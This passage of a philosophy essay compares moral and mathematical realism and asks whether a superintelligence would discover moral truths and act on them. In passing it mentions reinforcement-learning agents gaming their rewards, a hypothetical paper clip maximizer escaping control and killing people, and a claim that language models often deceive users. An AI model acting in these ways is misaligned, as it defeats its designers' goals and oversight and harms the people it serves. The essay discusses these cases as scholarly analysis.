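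A more serious limit is that this argument doesn't answer Field's question about reliability. Even if we cannot coherently use mathematics to argue ourselves out of mathematics, that doesn't explain why our mathematical beliefs are reliable. Similarly, a man with only one ruler and nothing else to measure with could never rely on his measurements to show that they were all worthless, but that doesn't explain how the ruler came to be accurate, or even show that it is. Woods himself says that his version of Harman's argument is not about reliability. He also allows that a debunking argument might give someone who is not yet a realist a reason not to become one. If he is right, mathematics and morality differ in what we can coherently doubt, but this doesn't affect the parity claim as a claim about explaining reliability.

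### Berry: the numbers without 17

Sharon Berry (2017), in *(Probably) not companions in guilt*, tries to explain mathematicians' reliability. She asks us to imagine mathematicians who decide to study the natural numbers without 17. They need a replacement whenever a sum or product would have been 17, and Berry suggests 13 for sums and 22 for products, so that 10 + 7 = 13. The subject would be dull, but the mathematicians would be discovering truths about a different structure, not making a mistake about the ordinary numbers.

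Moral realists cannot accept a similar pluralism about morality. Suppose that another community uses the word "permissible" as we do, to guide conduct, blame people and demand apologies, but applies it to very different acts. A realist will say that the two communities disagree about the same question and that at least one of them is wrong. Saying instead that they are right about permissibility-2 and we are right about permissibility-1 would be a weak form of realism.

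Moral realists therefore have to explain how we found the correct morality among all the coherent ones. Mathematical realists don't have to explain how we picked the correct structure, because nearly any coherent structure would have sufficed. They only have to explain how we tell coherent descriptions from incoherent ones and work out what follows from them.

Berry sketches how we might have learned to do this from ordinary objects. Whatever is actual is coherent, so if somebody doubts that three relations could hold in a certain complicated pattern, we can point out that friendship, being a nephew and having served in the military form that pattern in the Swedish royal family. We also notice that some things never happen. With three sundae toppings, people never choose more than eight different combinations, and the same limit applies to coin tosses and planets. We could suppose that each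 case has its own law of nature, but it is simpler to conclude that a ninth combination is incoherent. People who recognized such general limits would have wasted less time on impossible plans. Once they had some good rules, they could look for more general rules that unified them.

This story extends less well to infinite collections, which nobody has observed. Berry compares us to someone who has studied birds only in New Mexico and has to guess about birds in Canada. That person will get some things right, such as that Canadian birds have hollow bones, but should have fewer beliefs about them and hold those beliefs less firmly. She thinks the same is true in mathematics, where people are much surer about numbers than about very large sets.

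Berry's explanation uses Clarke-Doane's distinction between truths about lions and truths about numbers. She thinks true beliefs about things like lions can teach us what is coherent, which is most of what a mathematician needs to know. Her notion of realism is weaker than his, however. She requires only that mathematical questions have definite answers that we are not free to stipulate, so even philosophers who think that there are no numbers and that mathematics is an elaborate fiction can count as realists. A realist in Clarke-Doane's sense can use her explanation only by also supposing that there are enough mathematical objects to match nearly every coherent description.

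A moral realist might try to say something similar, as Kant and his followers have tried to derive morality from a kind of coherence in a person's principles of action. Berry thinks this looks much less promising, because an artificial intelligence that wanted only to make as many paper clips as possible seems perfectly coherent, and a moral realist would still say it was wrong about morality.

She concludes that philosophers who accept mathematical realism but reject moral realism because of this challenge are not hypocritical, given how the two research programs look today. She does not claim to have shown that the challenge is ultimately harder for moral realists, since they may find an answer that has no counterpart in mathematics, or her hopes for the mathematical answer may be mistaken.

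### Pluralism and the 2020 book

Clarke-Doane's book *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) also argues that morality and mathematics differ, partly for a similar reason. The difference is in whether their questions have unique answers. In summarizing the book, Clarke-Doane still maintains that our mathematical beliefs have no better claim than our moral beliefs to be self-evident, provable or supported by experience, and that anyone who rejects moral realism on epistemological grounds should reject mathematical realism too.

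Clarke-Doane's model is Euclid's parallel postulate, which in one common form says that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one line parallel to it. This is true in Euclidean geometry and false in others. Physicists can ask which geometry fits space, but in pure mathematics there is nothing to argue about, since each geometry correctly describes its own kind of space. He treats the Axiom of Choice the same way. This axiom, which mathematicians once argued over fiercely, says that for any collection of non-empty sets that do not overlap, there is a set with exactly one member from each. According to mathematical pluralism, the axiom is true of some set-like objects and false of others, so people who seem to disagree about it can both be right.

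Pluralism answers the reliability challenge by making it hard to go wrong. We could easily have accepted different axioms for sets, but we would then have had true beliefs about different things. (Berry is less liberal about this example. She thinks that our full conception of sets may be compatible with only one answer about Choice, even if the usual axioms don't settle it.)

Arithmetic is an exception to pluralism, as Clarke-Doane explains in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024). Pluralists need a definite fact about which theories are consistent, and this is as much a question about numbers as about theories. Kurt Gödel proved that if the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, are consistent, then they remain consistent when we add the statement that they are inconsistent. If the resulting theory described the numbers just as well as a theory that says the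 axioms are consistent, there would be no definite fact about whether they are. So Clarke-Doane holds that there is one true arithmetic and many true set theories. This leaves pluralism unable to explain our reliability about 1 + 1 = 2, which is where Joyce's comparison began. A realist about arithmetic apparently has to fall back on the claim that we could not easily have believed anything else.

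If we have to decide whether to kill one person to save five, we can't settle the matter by saying that killing is good in one sense and bad in another, because we still have to either do it or not. Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions are objective, in that they demand a single answer, but he thinks this is possible only because they are not questions about facts. He argues that even knowing all the moral facts would not settle what to do. Most of mathematics, by contrast, is real but not objective on his view. He therefore separates realism from objectivity, which philosophers usually treat as the same thing.

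In *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, Berry remarks that readers of Clarke-Doane's earlier work may at first be shocked and wonder whether he has changed sides. He has not quite, because he allows that a pluralist about moral facts could answer the reliability challenge just as a pluralist about sets can. He denies only that pluralism can help with the question of what to do. Berry does not see why it can't. She grants that we have to take a stand, but asks why we should think our stand is specially fitting in a way that would need explaining. A driver has to choose one side of the road, but need not believe that it is the one correct side. Berry also suggests that someone who understands the word "ought" and accepts that she ought to do something may already have formed the intention to do it, which would settle the question of what to do.

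### Carroll on mathematics that physics does not use

In *Reality Realism*, a 2025 response in *Analysis*, the physicist Sean Carroll resists Clarke-Doane's argument for treating arithmetic as an exception. He agrees that the evolutionary challenge applies to morality and mathematics in much the same way, and he is an antirealist about both. He thinks that only the physical world exists. He says that when physicists use mathematics, they are summarizing physical facts, and that, for example, "2 + 2 = 4" sums up what happens when someone who has two apples gets two more.

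Carroll is an if-thenist about the mathematics that physics does not use. He holds that the only truth there is that if we accept certain axioms, we can prove certain theorems. He imagines a kind of addition that, like a clock, starts again from 0 when it reaches some enormous number N. If the universe contains too few things for any collection to reach N, clock addition and ordinary addition will agree about every collection there is. Carroll concludes that there is no fact about which gives the true sum of N − 1 and N − 1. He is equally unworried about consistency, because scientists care whether some model of a theory represents the world accurately, and the world itself cannot be inconsistent.

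Clarke-Doane replies that if-thenism is hard to confine to the mathematics that physics does not use. Whether a theorem follows from some axioms, or whether the axioms are consistent, is itself a mathematical question, and the answer varies with the background theory. If there is no plain fact about consistency, there is no plain fact about whether a given physical theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory implies every statement, so there would also be no plain fact about what the physical theory predicts or whether an experiment confirms it.

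He gives the example of a computer that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms. Carroll is happy to believe that it would never stop, but he regards this as a question about physical reality. Clarke-Doane points out that nobody has run such a computer forever, and nobody will. The question is what *would* happen, and facts about the actual world do not obviously settle that. He takes seriously the possibility that the universe is finite. But a physicist who wants to do without infinity altogether would need a new account of what a theory or a proof is, and Clarke-Doane thinks nobody has yet given a satisfactory one.

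This reply is persuasive about consistency, and so about part of arithmetic, but it gives Carroll no reason to believe in sets that physics never uses. Carroll and Clarke-Doane disagree less than they seem to about the Continuum Hypothesis, since neither thinks there has to be one right answer. Carroll says we may add either the hypothesis or its negation to the usual axioms, and Clarke-Doane's pluralism implies that there are mathematical objects that make either choice true.

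## 2012 to 2026: would a superintelligence discover moral truths and act on them?

In 2012, the year of Clarke-Doane's paper, Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses humans at almost every kind of thinking, whose only final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It turns everything into paper clips, including us. If moral realism is true, though, one might hope that such a machine would realize it was doing something terrible and stop.

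As Leonard Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Olle Häggström argued in 2018 that moral realism supports this hope if we add two further views:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. It is possible to know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

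The third premise is a strong form of moral internalism. Many internalists hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. These figures don't show how many accept both, and Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism.

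*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, gives a more cautious version of the argument. It argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so they should tend to have true moral beliefs, and that moral beliefs influence what people aim at. It concludes only that a superintelligence would probably be moral. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, since a paper clip maximizer might be possible but unlikely. Armstrong defends the possibility in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He points out that anyone who denies it has to say that there is some goal no efficient machine could pursue, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one. That is very hard to believe, but Armstrong's argument doesn't show how likely such a machine is.

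### A robot and a sealed envelope

An essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, linked in a comment under the 2025 post, uses a robot called Rosie to explain why the second premise is open to doubt, even though a superintelligence would presumably know whatever there is to know. Rosie's only aim is to make the world score as highly as possible by a formula inside an envelope. She wakes up in a computer simulation, where her creator, Ed, tells her that the envelope is on his desk, outside the simulation, and that nobody has ever opened it. He also tells her that her ideas about the formula came from a phone call in which he asked Angela Merkel what reminded her of apple pie. Merkel's answers had something to do with helium, so he gave Rosie a strong sense that helium is what matters.

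Carlsmith thinks that Rosie has no idea what is in the envelope, and that she should realize this after hearing Ed's story. Reflecting on her feelings about helium will only make her enthusiasm for it more consistent. Greater intelligence wouldn't help. Rosie could work out the physics of her simulated world, because things in it affect her, but nothing she can observe depends on the formula. Many moral realists believe that moral facts cause nothing and explain nothing in the natural world. Carlsmith argues that if they are right, we are all in Rosie's position, and a superintelligence would be too, so the second premise doesn't follow from the first.

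Carlsmith also considers a version in which the envelope could not have contained any other formula, and Ed could not have made the simulation work without giving Rosie her feelings about helium. If the formula does favor helium, her belief could not easily have been false. Carlsmith still thinks she would be right by luck and would have no reason to expect to be right. Under Modal Security, Rosie seems able to keep her belief, which makes the example awkward for Clarke-Doane. But she could think her belief safe only by first assuming that the envelope favors helium.

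A realist can reply that moral facts explain some of our moral beliefs, so that we believe pain is bad partly because it is bad. Carlsmith thinks this is the best option for realists who put moral facts outside the natural world. But if minds can detect moral facts, then intelligent aliens should come to agree with us about morality, much as we expect them to agree that there is no largest prime. A paper clip maximizer should also come to see that happiness is better than paper clips, which Carlsmith does not believe would happen.

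### From calculus to ethics

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog expects a superintelligence to discover moral truths. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), he says he is about 85% confident in moral realism and about 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis. He thinks evolution gave us a general ability to reason, which we used to work out moral truths, so an AI with the same ability should be able to work them out.

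He supports this with a comparison to mathematics. An AI that took over the world would need to know calculus, and he regards mathematical facts as "non-natural", like moral ones. He thinks it would be odd if the AI could discover one kind but not the other.

Clarke-Doane's parity claim seems relevant here, but apparently nobody has applied the 2012 paper to the orthogonality thesis by name. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, found that researchers working on giving AI systems the right values had not discussed evolutionary debunking at all. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, still describes metaethical discussion of AI as "relatively underdeveloped". Carlsmith comes closest by referring readers to Clarke-Doane's 2020 book when he compares morality with mathematics. The connection is therefore an inference, and it helps Bentham's Bulldog less than one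 might expect.

The parity claim helps Bentham's Bulldog against an opponent who says that an AI could learn truths about numbers but not about right and wrong, because natural selection explains our moral beliefs whether or not they are true. If the parity claim is correct, she has to say the same about our mathematical beliefs. But she could accept that and conclude that an AI would have neither kind of knowledge. To rule this out, Bentham's Bulldog has to show that an AI would know facts about numbers as realists understand them. His evidence is that an AI would need calculus to take over the world.

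The example of the lions shows why that evidence is weak. P survived because of how many lions there were, and he would have survived even if there were no numbers. Likewise, a paper clip factory run by an AI will work if the AI's calculations give the right answers about steel and electricity, whether or not its beliefs about mathematical objects are true.

This is harder to show for calculus than for two lions. Field tried to restate Newtonian physics without referring to numbers, but Clarke-Doane doubts that modern physics allows a useful distinction between mathematical and physical things. If the AI can't describe steel and electricity without numbers, perhaps its success is evidence that numbers exist. In an exchange with Clarke-Doane, the philosopher Paul Horwich similarly argues that the use of mathematics in science justifies our mathematical beliefs, and that no one has found anything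 comparable for moral beliefs. Clarke-Doane disagrees, but if Horwich is right, the AI could know mathematics for a reason that doesn't help it with morality.

Pluralism raises a different problem for the comparison. If it is right about sets, an AI with consistent axioms can hardly go wrong about them. Most moral realists reject pluralism about morality, so they can't explain moral knowledge this way. If they accepted it, an AI could easily find moral truths, but those truths might be about permissibility-2, a rival standard that permits turning people into paper clips. Neither option gives a reason to expect the AI to discover *our* morality. Bentham's Bulldog could appeal to arithmetic instead, since Clarke-Doane makes it an exception to pluralism.

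An AI's ability to prove mathematical theorems doesn't help either, because proofs start from assumptions. Clarke-Doane quotes the philosopher James Rachels, who contrasted morality with mathematics because "in mathematics there are proofs". But an AI that proves a theorem from the Axiom of Choice has shown that the theorem follows from the axiom, not that the axiom is true. It could also explore what follows if the axiom is false. It could do the same in ethics by working out what utilitarianism implies, and then what follows if only paper clips matter. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post compared moral assumptions to Euclid's postulates and suggested that an intelligent being with different ones could develop a coherent morality that we would find evil.

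The parity claim may also not carry over from people to machines. Clarke-Doane's test of reliability is how easily we could have believed otherwise, and evolution arguably left us little chance of having different beliefs about simple sums or about caring for our children. An AI's moral beliefs seem less secure, because engineers could presumably train it to accept almost any moral view without making it worse at chemistry, whereas an AI that believed that 1 + 1 = 0 would be bad at almost everything. Clarke-Doane was writing about human beliefs, but by his test, a machine's reliability about morality seems harder to explain than its reliability about simple arithmetic.

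### Knowing without caring

Even if a superintelligence knew the moral truths, it would still need some reason to care about them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say that the usual argument for fearing superintelligence relies on two different ideas of intelligence. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence like ours, only greater, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for skill at reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone raised to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to live, and a more intelligent machine could presumably do the same.

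Dung replies that a machine could have the ability to change its goal but no motive to do so. If its only goal is to make paper clips, it can predict that a kinder version of itself would make fewer of them. It might answer moral questions better than any human philosopher and still have no motive to act on the answers. Humans seem to revise their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations. One is that our real final goals are basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is not very convincing, since people have starved themselves for a cause. The other explanation, that humans and machines may differ, is more plausible because of how engineers train AI.

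In reinforcement learning, engineers can reward almost anything, and the system learns to get as much reward as possible. Some systems trained to play video games have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points, even though it made no sense as a way to play. Dung admits that this evidence is limited. Perhaps only some rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, in which case having those abilities would somewhat limit what goals it could have.

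The AI safety researcher davidad holds a similar view about language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. In a 2026 *Dialogue* with Gabriel Alfour, he says that AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, had convinced him that strategic ability can exist without moral ability. He now thinks the most efficient way to build a capable system is to have it learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent, and that recent models have come to understand what goodness is. Alfour replies that the models give contradictory moral answers depending on how one words the question. Davidad accepts that they often try to deceive their users.

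Davidad also predicts, in another 2026 dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, that independent minds would come to value compassion and the relief of suffering. His theory is that every consistent mathematical universe exists, and that to be ethical is to live in the ways that the largest coalition of minds across those universes would favor. The theory relies on mathematics for the existence of these other minds, whereas Bentham's Bulldog uses mathematics as a model for moral knowledge.

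Language models are poor evidence for his prediction because they have learned from much the same human writing, which would explain their agreement even if there were no moral truths. Models that had absorbed humane values from that writing might still be safer than AlphaZero, whether or not they had discovered any moral truths.

Moral internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgment always motivates at least a little. Dung argues that this is a view about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what intelligent beings will do, so it doesn't remove the need to ask how a machine acquired its motives. A professor of ethics might always give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that she isn't really making moral judgments, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what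 other people call obligatory.

They would also have to say that a machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong if it told us so and then turned us all into paper clips. As Dung remarks, this "is not comforting". His reply also weakens the second premise. If nobody can make a moral judgment without being moved by it, then a machine needs the right motives before it can have moral knowledge, and we can't infer this knowledge from its intelligence alone.

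### Ought and ought-twin

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a machine that knew the moral truths and ignored them would be irrational. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains unless they will happen on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. This choice seems irrational even though the man is getting what he wants. If a preference like his can be irrational, a preference for paper clips may be too, and a fully rational machine would then give it up.

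An argument in Clarke-Doane's 2020 book raises a problem for this reply, and he develops it further in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026). Suppose that we really ought to kill one person to save five. We can describe another standard, "ought-twin", which people could use to guide and criticize conduct just as we use "ought", but which forbids the killing. Then we ought to kill the one, and we ought-twin not to. Someone could know both facts and still wonder which standard to follow. It is true that she ought to do what she ought to do, but telling her so doesn't help, because she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do.

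The argument does not depend on what "ought" means. Even if everyone used the word for the same standard, that would be a fact about language, and it would not settle whether to kill someone. Clarke-Doane is writing about people, but the argument seems to apply to a machine that deliberates. A paper clip maximizer could agree that it ought to spare us and that it would be irrational not to. It could add that, by a different standard, it "ought-twin" to make paper clips and that doing so would be "rational-twin". It would not have made a factual mistake that greater intelligence could correct.

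Realists might answer that "ought" picks out a more natural property, one that marks a real division in the world, while "ought-twin" picks out an artificial one. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund to explain why this answer fails. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and the foods one community likes all contain a certain chemical element. Its word then marks the more natural division, but this hardly shows that its members have better taste. Realists could say instead that naturalness is itself a standard we ought to follow, but then there will be a rival standard, naturalness-twin, and we will have to choose again.

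A more fundamental reply is that asking what to do is the same as asking what we ought to do, so knowing the answer to one settles the other. Clarke-Doane asks what "settles" means here. If it describes a factual relation between knowledge and decisions, he says there will also be a relation of settling-twin. If it expresses a commitment to act, then the commitment closes the question, and a commitment is not another piece of knowledge. The first half of this answer seems too quick, because inventing the word "settling-twin" does not show that anyone could make up her mind in that way. The second half is stronger, because a person who knew all the facts would still have to decide what to do.

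Clarke-Doane also considers Sarah McGrath's objection that some facts seem to settle questions of this kind. If you know that it will rain, you don't wonder whether to expect rain. He answers that what will happen doesn't by itself imply what we ought to expect, and that even the rules of logic leave room to ask whether to reason by them. McGrath's example is still persuasive as a description of ordinary life, where knowing that it will rain is hardly different from expecting rain, but it is much easier to know that you ought to do something without deciding to do it.

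The argument concerns deliberation, not motivation, and Clarke-Doane warns against confusing the two. A weak-willed person, for example, can feel a strong urge to do something they have decided against. The argument is therefore compatible with internalism and does not refute Häggström's third premise. A machine that sincerely judged it ought to spare us might feel some motivation to do so, as the strong internalist says it must, and still have to decide whether to spare us.
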